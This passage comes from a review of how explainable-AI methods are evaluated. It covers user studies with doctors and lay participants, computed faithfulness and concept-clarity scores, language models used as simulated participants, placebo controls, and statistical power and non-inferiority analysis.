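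The first two conditions make sense because people who can already do a task have little to gain, and they can correct a model's concepts only if they can see for themselves whether each one is present. The third is harder to interpret, since people who choose to experiment with a model may also be more careful in general. Bogani adds that people may lose trust in a model when it gets concepts wrong. This could protect them from bad advice or make them reject a right answer because of one mistaken concept that hardly affected it.

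Trials with doctors have found smaller gains. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 trial, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Explanations in terms specific to their field raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on moles and on melanomas) by 2.8 percentage points compared with using AI without explanations. On 16 images, that is roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Eye-tracking also suggested that the dermatologists had to think harder when they disagreed with the AI.

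The order in which doctors see different kinds of support can make such gains hard to interpret. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Chanda and colleagues in which 116 clinicians diagnosed the same skin lesions three times. They worked first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with explanations based on the characteristics dermatologists look for. Any improvement in the last round could come partly from seeing the lesions again.

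Doctors' experience may also matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. It also cites a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the X-ray than with prototype-based ones. The radiologists were largely unaware that the type of explanation had influenced them, so doctors' own reports may not show which type helps them.

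Much of the other clinical evidence on concepts consists of opinions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest prospective study, with 46 participants at six hospitals, doctors judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. The review also compares three studies of prostate scans. Two studies with ten radiologists each found no benefit from heat-map-style explanations, while a third, with seven radiologists, reported that interactive concepts improved understanding, trust and the accuracy of their scores. The review cites this contrast as evidence that the type of explanation matters, but the studies had different designs and few radiologists, so the contrast is better seen as a reason to run a larger trial that directly compares the two types of explanation.

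## Can a computed score predict what people will understand?

If a computed score could predict how much an explanation will help people, researchers would rarely need user studies. They could check the score against the results of one user study, then use it to compare thousands of explanations with little extra effort. Researchers have tried this with faithfulness scores, with scores for how clear a concept is, and with language models that take the place of participants.

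### Faithfulness as a predictor

Faithfulness is the obvious score to try, because an explanation that misdescribes a network should lead people to wrong predictions. Nobody knows the true explanation of a real network's output, so *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used invented data and an invented AI. Its 200 participants saw curves that the AI supposedly sorted into class A and class B. Each curve was a random walk of 200 points with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added over 30 points at a random place. The random walk had bumps of similar size, so people needed a heat map to find the added peak or valley.

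Baer and colleagues varied the heat map's correctness by shifting it sideways. In one group it fully covered the added peak or valley. In the others it overlapped by 85%, 70% or 55%, and the rest of the heat map lay on a neighbouring part of the curve. The heat maps otherwise looked the same in every group. Participants predicted whether the AI would answer A or B for 20 curves with feedback, then for 20 more without it, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Even a correct heat map showed only where to look, so participants had to work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

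| Correctness of the heat map | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

Less correct heat maps made predictions worse. Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, and 16.5 points lower at 55%, and neither drop is plausibly due to chance. At 85%, accuracy was 6.6 points lower than at 100%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the data fit both a large effect and none. This uncertainty matters because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ in correctness by about 15 points.

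Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55% correctness. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler explanation is that people at 70% correctness were only 4.4 points above guessing, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. If everyone had guessed on all 20 curves, the standard deviation would have been about 11 points, not far below the 13.1 and 12.5 in the table. The two earlier drops in accuracy, of 6.6 and 8.1 points, were about equal, so a steady decline that stops at chance fits the results as well as a threshold does.

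The averages also don't show that some people learned to predict the AI and others did not. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower correctness therefore reduced the number of people who learned, instead of making everyone slightly worse. The means and standard deviations imply that correctness accounts for only about 13% of the variation in individual accuracy. Some of the rest is luck, since each person made only 20 test predictions, but even a perfect measure of correctness would do little to predict whether a particular reader will understand.

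Some participants predicted accurately without being able to name the rule. After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 who did well with fully correct heat maps, 12 named peaks and valleys, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. Luck is unlikely to explain their scores, because someone guessing would get 16 or more right only about once in 170 attempts. Those who didn't name the rule may have learned to use the heat maps without grasping it, or may have been unable to put it into words. A score that tracks how well people predict can therefore fail to show whether they know the rule.

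Asking people whether they understood would not have been a good substitute for testing them. At 55% correctness, the group as a whole predicted barely better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At full correctness, 59% agreed.

Every group saw some kind of heat map, so the study can't show whether a 70% correct one is useless or misleading. The study also tested only heat maps, whereas a concept-based explanation can misname its concepts as well as misstate their contributions. Large errors would probably harm understanding of concept-based explanations too, but the percentages from this experiment don't apply to them. Baer and colleagues say that concept-based explanations would need their own way of varying correctness.

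### Comparing real methods

In practice, researchers choose between methods that differ in many ways besides faithfulness. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) compared six heat-map methods in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, of whom 723 passed the screening. Participants studied pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the network's answers for new pictures without heat maps.

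One network told huskies from wolves by the background. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can't tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. One group saw no heat maps, and another saw placebo heat maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the network at all. Colin and colleagues defined the utility of a method as

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

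A value above 1 means that the explanations helped.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People trained with Grad-CAM predicted 82.5% of the network's answers on huskies and wolves, compared with 61.6% without heat maps. On foxes, no method helped, and Grad-CAM had the lowest utility. Colin and colleagues then compared utility with a faithfulness score based on deleting pixels and found no clear link. If anything, the least useful methods on the first two tasks were among the most faithful.

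This doesn't contradict Baer and colleagues, who varied only correctness. The six real methods also differ in how blurred or detailed their heat maps are, and these differences may matter more to people than a modest difference in faithfulness. The deletion score may also be part of the problem, since Colin and colleagues note that such scores are known to favour methods that remove parts of the image in the same way as the test. With only six methods, a correlation within one task would have to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate link.

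Baer and colleagues cite two other image studies with similar results. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between computed scores and how well people classified images with an AI's help. Kares and colleagues compared three heat-map methods and found that which one was best depended on whether they used computed scores, people's own ratings or objective tests.

A different computed score did better in the experiment by Colin and colleagues. They used software that approximates human judgments of similarity to compare the regions each method highlighted for the two classes. The more alike those regions looked, the less the heat maps helped. For example, marking the ears of both kinds of fox doesn't show how the ears differ. But much of this correlation may reflect differences between the tasks, since every method highlighted similar-looking regions on the foxes. Three tasks are also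 too few to establish a rule. The finding is a reason to expect concepts to help where heat maps fail, though the study didn't test concept-based explanations.

### Scoring the clarity of a concept

A faithfulness score also leaves out whether people can tell what a concept stands for. Some researchers measure this with a second network that stands in for the human eye. The C²-score (for concept consistency), which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced along with FaCT, uses DINOv2, a vision network that is good at matching corresponding parts of different objects. DINOv2 describes each pixel p of an image I with a list of numbers, hₚ(I). The C²-score averages these lists over the image, giving most weight to the pixels that activate the concept:

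Eₖ(I) = Σₚ aₖₚ(I) hₚ(I)

Here aₖₚ(I) is the share of concept k's heat map that falls on pixel p. The result describes what the concept responded to in that image. The next step compares the descriptions for every pair of different images, I and J:

consistencyₖ = Σ sₖ(I) sₖ(J) cos(Eₖ(I), Eₖ(J))

where sₖ(I) is the image's share of the concept's total activation and cos is the cosine similarity. The C²-score is the average consistency of all the concepts minus the consistency of a random concept with random heat maps.

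Suppose a concept is active in three images, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cosine similarity is 0.9 for the first and second image, 0.8 for the first and third, and 0.7 for the second and third. Each pair counts twice, so the consistency is 2 × (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.7), or about 0.51. Even if all three pairs matched perfectly, the consistency would be only 0.62, because the sum leaves out each image's comparison with itself. With ten equally weighted images the maximum is 0.90, so concepts that depend on only a few images are at a slight disadvantage.

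Subtracting the random concept's consistency makes comparisons between methods fairer. That consistency is almost zero over all of ImageNet but averages 0.40 within a single class, because photographs of the same kind of thing resemble each other. CRAFT searches for concepts one class at a time, so its score would be too high without the subtraction. In the last block of a ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts had a C²-score of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the channels of the same kind of network without a sparse autoencoder.

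Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the score with the ratings from their user study. For each of the 38 volunteers, they calculated the rank correlation between the person's ratings of late-layer concepts and the computed scores. All 38 correlations were positive; 33 were above 0.4, and 20 of those were above 0.7.

The difference between FaCT's concepts and the plain channels could produce some of this agreement. Volunteers rated both, and FaCT's concepts received higher ratings and higher scores. A score that depended only on which method a concept came from would therefore still correlate with the ratings. Each person answered 23 late-layer questions, on average 20 about FaCT's concepts and three about channels. If the channels came last in both rankings and the rankings were otherwise unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.34. The gap between methods might therefore explain much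 of the weaker correlations, but not 20 correlations above 0.7. Calculating correlations for FaCT's concepts alone would remove the effect of this gap. The 38 results are also not independent, because about four people rated each set of questions.

The check covered only the late layer of one network, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also use the score for earlier layers and other networks. Concepts in early layers are often simple patterns such as curves, which DINOv2 may judge differently from people. The researchers acknowledge that a study designed to test the score could reveal more, and that it is still unclear where DINOv2 falls short for different kinds of concept.

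### SemanticLens and the machine interpretability score

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, take a similar approach. They collect the images that activate a unit most strongly, crop each to the relevant region and have a vision network such as DINOv2 turn each crop into a list of numbers, v. For n crops, the clarity of the unit is the average similarity of all pairs:

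clarity = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

A second score measures whether a unit responds to several unrelated things. A clustering program splits the crops into two groups, and the score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the groups' totals. A unit that responds to both feathers and sunsets should score high.

Dreyer and colleagues tested these measures in separate studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some participants rated how easily they could see a common theme in a set of crops, and others counted the themes. A third group saw three sets of crops, two of them from the same unit, and picked the odd one out. The computed measures had correlations above 0.74 with people's answers.

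The researchers kept 218 of the 306 completed surveys for these comparisons. In the odd-one-out study they kept 59 of 108, excluding anyone who was right less than 55% of the time or who became more confident as the sets looked more alike to them. Filtering makes sense on a website where people are paid by the task and often rush. But it also removes people who tried and could not see the pattern, and a score of human understanding should cover them too.

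People found the odd set in 85.6% of cases, while the computed similarities found it in over 97%. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that computed measures may be more reliable than people. That helps in checking whether two concepts differ, but it is a drawback in predicting human understanding, because the score will separate some concepts that people can't tell apart.

The participants judged only units from networks in the ResNet family. Dreyer and colleagues then used the measures to rate other networks and found that vision transformers, a newer design, scored lower on clarity than ResNets. Some of that difference may come from the cropping. Their usual method did not work on transformers, and the coarser one they used instead may have left in more distracting background, which they say lowers the clarity score.

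Another option is to learn a score from people's answers. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) offers a dataset of more than 130,000 human responses for this purpose, each with a choice, a confidence rating and a reaction time. Two plausible predictors, a clear activation peak in one part of the image and sparse activation, did not predict which units people found easier to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues later proposed a machine interpretability score, which replaces the participant in such a task with a computed measure of image similarity, and compared it with human responses. The dataset is large enough to be a much firmer basis for validation than 38 raters. But it records whether people could tell what activates a unit, so a score based on it can't show whether they would predict the network's output.

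### Language models as participants

For text, language models can replace human participants. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes this method for sparse autoencoders. One language model describes the texts that activate a concept, and a prediction task then tests the description. OpenAI researchers introduced the approach in 2023, using GPT-4 to simulate the activations. Delphi, a later system from the research group EleutherAI, cut the cost about 150-fold. These scores measure how well a description fits the concept, but not whether it helps anyone predict the output.

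Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, ran forward simulation entirely with language models. Their classifiers sorted texts, for example by guessing someone's profession from a short biography. The explanations showed each concept as the five words that activated it most, along with its importance for each class. The language model read these explanations, usually saw some texts with the classifier's answers, and then predicted the classifier's answers for new texts without further explanations. GPT-4o-mini completed 24,560 experimental settings for about $7.

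Explanations based on non-negative matrix factorization, the technique that CRAFT uses, came first overall. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis shared second place. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition did worse than giving no explanation. Methods with better faithfulness scores and simpler concepts tended to rank higher.

Two Gemini models produced similar rankings, which makes the result less dependent on one language model. It doesn't show that people would agree, since language models learn from similar texts and may share the same tendencies. Poché and colleagues cite a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues in which language models' results correlated with people's, but they acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the concept methods in the same order.

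When GPT-4o-mini saw the real class names, explanations made no significant difference, apparently because it could infer the profession without the explanations. Poché and colleagues therefore also ran versions that replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and in those versions the explanations clearly helped.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, repeated the experiments with newer language models and found that both versions can mislead. The researchers chose the test texts so that the classifier was right on half of them. A language model that always gave the true profession would therefore score 50%. Yet the language models scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the class names. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the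 classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its answers.

Adding explanations changed little. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept for dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another method listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods averaged 0.712 on these professions, though most people would surely find the first description more informative. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most when the texts were hard to classify, for example when the choice was between anger and annoyance.

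Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only names the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real method. Once the language model can match each label to a profession, it can classify the texts itself. Disguising the words in the explanation would not fully solve this, because synonyms can also reveal the profession.

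People also rely on what they already know, which is why Colin and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers in two of their three tasks. But a language model has far more background knowledge than a lay participant on most subjects, so a task that forces people to rely on the explanation may not force a language model to. The language models in the 2026 study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. Stronger models might make better use of the explanations, but they would also do better without them.

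A convincing validation would give people and language models the same explanations and compare how they rank the methods. It would also include tasks that neither can solve from general knowledge and check whether they make the same mistakes. Similar average accuracy would not be enough, because people and language models could find different explanations helpful and still do equally well overall.

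### What one validation supports

A correlation between a computed score and human ratings describes the people and concepts in the study. It supports using the score on similar concepts for similar people, for example to find the least clear of FaCT's thousands of late-layer concepts. It gives weaker support for using the score to compare two good methods, because a correlation depends on how much the concepts vary.

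Suppose a score correlates at 0.75 with people's ratings across concepts that range from obvious to meaningless. Among concepts whose scores have only half that spread, the correlation falls to about 0.49, even if the relationship between score and rating is the same. With a quarter of the spread, it falls to about 0.27. Researchers usually compare new methods with other good ones, so the concepts' scores are likely to fall in a narrow range.

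Applying a score to different people or images is riskier. The participants in the SemanticLens studies judged everyday photographs. A dermatologist may see three distinct patterns where those participants would see similar brown patches, and DINOv2 might also represent the patterns as similar. A score validated on clarity ratings also may not predict what people will do with an explanation. MCD's concepts, for example, were recognisable but hard to match.

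### Why tuning can break a score

Once developers start trying to raise a score, its correlation with people's ratings may weaken further, an example of what economists call Goodhart's law. The problem begins when developers select concepts by their scores. If the correlation is 0.75 and a developer picks a concept that scores two standard deviations above average, people will on average rate it only 1.5 standard deviations above average. The rest of the high score comes from things the score measures that people don't care about.

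A score can predict understanding less well once a network is trained to raise it, because training can produce concepts unlike any in the validation study. A concept that responds only to near-identical photographs would have an excellent C²-score, but people would learn little from it about how the network handles other images. A method that uses DINOv2 to find its concepts would have an advantage if the score were also computed with DINOv2. In the *ConSim* experiments, a developer who optimized only for the score measured with class names hidden would end up with explanations that just name the class.

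Dreyer and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overreliance on a few of them. In one type of network, they found that dropout made individual units clearer by their measure but also more redundant. Several clear units that all show flamingo feathers may be hard to tell apart, as MCD's concepts were, and a clarity score alone would not reveal this problem. Dreyer and colleagues noticed the trade-off because they also measured redundancy. They recommend such measures as a way to improve networks without expensive user studies, but their own user studies covered only networks that they had not tuned in this way.

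The safest remedy is to test the tuned method on new participants. Colin and colleagues estimate that evaluating one method on one of their tasks costs about $50.

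## What can a user study show about an explanation, and what can it not?

A user study records what people say, predict or decide after they see an explanation. These responses do not show directly whether the explanation is faithful, because people may like a false explanation or fail to use a true one.

### Approval of empty explanations

People can be satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing new. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to decide at what age hypothetical Americans should start drawing Social Security, the state pension. The best age depends on factors such as lifespan and marital status. Everyone practised on ten cases, seeing the best ages after each answer, and then did ten more without help.

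During practice, one group also got real explanations from an "AI agent", for example that people with long lifespans should file later to increase their monthly payments. A second group got placebo explanations, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits, and a third group got none. In the test, participants' answers were off by an average of 2.52 years after real explanations, 2.87 after none and 3.05 after placebos. The group with real explanations did significantly better than the placebo group, but the two were about equally satisfied with the agent. Any difference in satisfaction was probably smaller than half a point on a seven-point scale.

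This result is narrower than it sounds because only one of the three statements behind the satisfaction score mentioned the agent's explanations. The other two were about enjoying the agent or working with it. Participants also rated three statements about whether the explanations had helped. Real explanations scored somewhat higher on these, though not significantly (p = 0.091), and people who gave higher scores also tended to do better in the test. Ratings therefore provide some information about learning, but too little to replace a test.

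### Placebos in tests with right answers

Placebos are just as useful when a study measures performance. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One model in each pair had learned from New York listings, and the other was less accurate because it had learned from Los Angeles listings. Participants saw bar charts of how much each feature, such as the number of bedrooms, mattered to each model, and chose the model they thought was more accurate.

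Each participant saw one of four kinds of importance score. Two came from ridge and lasso regression, simple models whose weights served as the explanation. The third came from SHAP, a standard method for explaining more complex models, and the fourth was random. The models used either 19 numerical features or those 19 plus eight others, most of them categorical. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

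| Importance scores | 19 features | With eight more |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random scores contain no information about the models, so the 60.2% is surprising. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants, against the instructions, chose the model with the smaller displayed error. That strategy gives the right answer for five of the ten pairs with 19 features and six of the ten with more features, which almost exactly matches the placebo results.

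Without the placebo group, lasso's 54.3% would look slightly better than guessing, but the placebo group scored 60.2%, which makes lasso look worse than no information. Only SHAP with the larger set of features did clearly better than the placebo. This doesn't show that SHAP's scores were faithful, because the task was to pick the more accurate model, not to work out how either model reached its predictions.

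Much of a real improvement in accuracy can also be a placebo effect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to a model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Colin and colleagues included placebo heat maps in their experiments because any explanation might make participants pay more attention.

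The problem also arises when language models replace human participants. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), two language models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations made the models more confident but not measurably more accurate, and a placebo test indicated that the extra confidence came from the presence of text, regardless of its content.

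### What failure and success leave open

If people can't predict a network's output from its explanations, the explanations may be false, or people may have misread true ones. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, many people predicted poorly even with fully correct heat maps. When asked what pattern the AI used, some participants described only the highlighting and not the curve.

In the groups with less correct heat maps, participants could accurately describe a trend in the highlighted part of the curve and still be wrong about the AI, because the heat map had marked the wrong part. A low score can therefore come from misreading a correct explanation or from correctly reading an incorrect one, and with a real network, researchers seldom know which has happened. Asking participants separately what the explanation shows and what the network will do would help to distinguish the two.

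Correct predictions of a model's output are also ambiguous evidence that an explanation helped, because people can often predict an accurate image classifier's output by looking at the picture. Baer and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which participants often classified images correctly even when the heat maps located the relevant region poorly.

An explanation can also give away the answer. Colin and colleagues imagine a heat map that encodes only the network's prediction. People who saw it during a test would predict the network's output perfectly but learn nothing about how the network works. Colin and colleagues therefore left the heat maps out of the test. Participants could look back at the training examples, which made the test depend less on memory. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, because people who do a task first without explanations and then with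 them may improve through practice.

Hiding the explanation is a good way to test whether people have learned a general rule. It is less suitable for explanations meant to help with one case at a time, such as a list of concepts that a doctor reads while looking at a scan.

### What each comparison rules out

Each control condition rules out a different alternative explanation of a good result.

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What remains open |
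|---|---|---|
| No explanation | People would have done as well from the input and their own knowledge | Whether the content of the explanation helped |
| Placebo explanation | The gain came from extra attention or other information on the screen | Whether something simpler would have helped as much |
| Random concepts | People would have found a pattern in anything | Whether the network relies on the real concepts |
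| Plain examples with the network's answers | Seeing what the network does would have been enough | Whether people have the right idea of why it does it |
| Network with a planted rule | People have settled on a plausible but wrong rule | Whether the result holds for networks whose rules nobody knows |

The planted rule works as a control only if the network has learned it, as Sixt and colleagues made sure theirs had.

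Two studies of language models show why random concepts are worth including. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. Another language model scored how well a description of each concept fitted the texts that activated it. The ordinary concepts scored 0.90 and the partly random ones 0.87.

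The directions were only partly random. In one version, each concept's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, but it could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a pattern that the network had learned. Unrelated directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions have similarities close to zero, so the constraint still left training a lot of freedom to find learned patterns.

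Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language models themselves. In many settings, concepts found in the randomised models scored about as well as those from trained models, though the gap was wider for small models. Many of the concepts from randomised models responded to only one or a few words or word fragments. Such concepts are easy to describe, even though they don't depend on anything a network has learned. In the later layers of trained models, concepts were less tied to particular words.

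Both studies used scores computed by language models. A study with human participants could use the same control by mixing in concepts from a randomised network. If participants found these as clear as the trained network's concepts, clarity would not be evidence that a concept reflects something the network learned.

### Simplified tasks and real ones

Researchers often give participants a simplified task and assume the results will apply to real use. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this assumption with photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether the proportion of fat in each meal was above a given level, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either with four similar meals or with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

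In the simplified task, participants saw the explanation and the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. The researchers kept data from 183 people. Participants predicted 64% of the answers correctly with either kind of explanation, but 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar meals.

In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. They were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's answers and 74% with its answers and explanations. This time, 63% of those who saw explanations preferred the ingredient lists, and they also put more trust in the AI that used them. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, and 63% with similar meals.

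Buçinca and colleagues conclude that simplified tasks may not predict results on real ones, and that people's preferences may not predict their performance. They suggest that the simplified task forced participants to study the explanations, whereas participants in the real task could skip them and accept the AI's answer. When 11 more people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as participants in the simplified task had. Talking about the explanations may have made them think harder.

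The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal in preferences is probably not a fluke. The evidence on performance is less clear-cut, because results from the simplified task missed an important difference between the explanations but did not favour the less helpful ones. Oddly, people doing the simplified task preferred the explanations that helped people catch more errors, while people doing the real task preferred the others. One study on food can't show how often simplified tasks mislead, but it is a good reason to check their results on the real task before relying on them.

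The rise from 68% to 74% is also less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests. The degrees of freedom show that the analysis treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent, although answers from the same person tend to be similar.

### No effect, or not enough data?

How easily a study can miss a real effect depends on its statistical power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. When Baer and colleagues planned their experiment, they assumed that participants' accuracy would have a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points. With 50 people in each group, the difference between two groups would then have a standard error of

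17.3 × √(2/50) = 3.46 points

A one-tailed test at the 5% level counts a drop in accuracy as significant if it is larger than about 1.645 standard errors. For the study to find a significant drop 80% of the time, the true drop must be about 0.84 standard errors larger than that:

(1.645 + 0.84) × 3.46 ≈ 8.6 points

Accuracy varied more than expected in the experiment itself. The standard deviation was 23.7 points with fully correct heat maps and 17.9 with 85% correct ones, which made the standard error 4.16 points. The study therefore had 80% power only if the true drop was at least about 10.3 points. The observed drop was 6.6 points. If that was the true drop, the study had about a 48% chance of detecting it, and it would have needed about 125 people per group instead of 51 to reach 80% power.

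A study with low power might miss an effect, so a null result doesn't show that the effect is negligible. To show that, researchers need a different test, such as a non-inferiority test, in which they choose a margin in advance and check whether the data rule out a loss that large. Baer and colleagues chose a margin of 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions.

| Drop in correctness | Drop in accuracy | Standard error | Test for any drop | Test against a 10-point drop | Conclusion |
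|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 points | 4.2 points | p = 0.059 | p = 0.206 | Not enough data |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 points | 2.6 points | p = 0.232 | p = 0.001 | A drop of 10 points or more is unlikely |

The drop was not significant in either row under the ordinary test. In the first row, the observed drop is only 0.8 standard errors short of the 10-point margin, so a loss of that size is still quite possible. In the second, it is 3.1 standard errors short. But both groups in the second row were close to guessing, so the result does not show that the same loss of correctness would be harmless when people understand more.

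The result depends on the margin, since the first comparison would have passed with a margin of 15 points and the second would have failed with a margin of 5. Researchers should therefore choose and justify the margin before they see the data. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (2019), a paper on this kind of test, recommends this.

The same reasoning applies to claims that explanations do not help, where the margin is the smallest gain worth having. Lukassen and colleagues report that written explanations improved accuracy on none of their five tasks. However, their result for the first task is inconclusive. They required a 95% probability that an effect was small enough to ignore before concluding that there was practically no effect, but found only a 35% probability for the full set of information, including the explanation.

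### How much could an explanation help at best?

Even a very large study can't find a benefit if the task makes one impossible. Guo and colleagues therefore propose calculating the largest possible benefit first. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each kind of evidence occurs with each true answer and always makes the best choice given the evidence.

Suppose doctors judge whether skin lesions are harmless, and 70% of them are. The figures are invented.

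| Decision-maker | Correct |
|---|---|
| Someone who always answers "harmless" | 70% |
| Doctors without explanations | 85% |
| Doctors with explanations | 88% |
| Ideal decision-maker with the photographs | 90% |

The photographs can improve decisions by at most 20 points, from 70% to 90%. Guo and colleagues call this maximum improvement the theoretic value of explanation. If the ideal decision-maker could do no better than 85% from the doctors' answers alone, the photographs could add at most 5 more points. The explanations added 3 points, more than half of those 5.

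In her blog post about the framework, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends checking the first two figures before running an experiment on explanations. If either is small, a null result is weak evidence against the explanation, because the task left little room for it to help.

The reanalysis of earlier experiments illustrates this. In the study of fake hotel reviews, people's unaided judgments captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, so explanations had plenty of room to help, and they did. Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own judgments reflected, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted this with a calculation before running the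 study.

Under this framework, an explanation computed only from the input and the model's output can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Any benefit to real people must come from helping them use information they already had. This limit applies to decisions about the world, such as whether a lesion in a photograph is harmful. Someone who wants to know how the network works can still learn something new from an explanation, because the photograph doesn't show the network's internal calculations.

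The upper limit is hard to estimate for images. Almost every photograph is unique, so in a naive calculation the ideal decision-maker is always right. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs, but the grouping may discard details that an expert would use. Doctors may also know things about a patient that are not in the data. The estimate is useful for identifying tasks with little room for improvement, but it isn't a strict limit on what people can achieve.

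### Are user studies always necessary?

Pičulin and colleagues argue that user studies are the key to knowing how valuable explanations are, because explainable AI aims to meet the needs of society. On this view, a computed score is not enough to show an explanation's value. The evidence has to come from studies in which people who resemble the intended users do something close to their real task, and the studies must include a baseline or a placebo for comparison. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise hold that explanations are valuable only if the people concerned can understand and act on them, though they would also accept other kinds of study, such as interviews.

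Their exemption for research that aims only at scientific knowledge of a network's internals seems right. A claim that a network represents a certain pattern, or that removing the pattern changes the output, is a claim about the network. Lay people's opinions are no more relevant to it than to a claim about the structure of a protein. The evidence needed for such a claim includes interventions on the network, tests on systems with known contents, and comparisons with random baselines.

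Tests without users can be just as damaging as a failed user study, and can reveal failures that no survey of how clear the concepts seem could detect. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns and tested whether four kinds of sparse autoencoder could recover them. In the more realistic of two versions, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the patterns and the best recovered 43%.

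A scientific result needs evidence from users once someone claims it will help people. An experiment by Guo and colleagues falls between a scientific result and a claim about helping people. They trained one language model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. The task was to tell from a model's most important sparse autoencoder concepts whether its training data included toxic comments. By their calculation, three concepts contained nearly all the useful information. But the decision-maker in the experiment gained only 2 points in accuracy from three concepts and 4 points from five.

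The information was therefore present, but the reader used little of it. The reader was Qwen3-14B, a language model used in place of a person, so the experiment doesn't show how well a human auditor would do.
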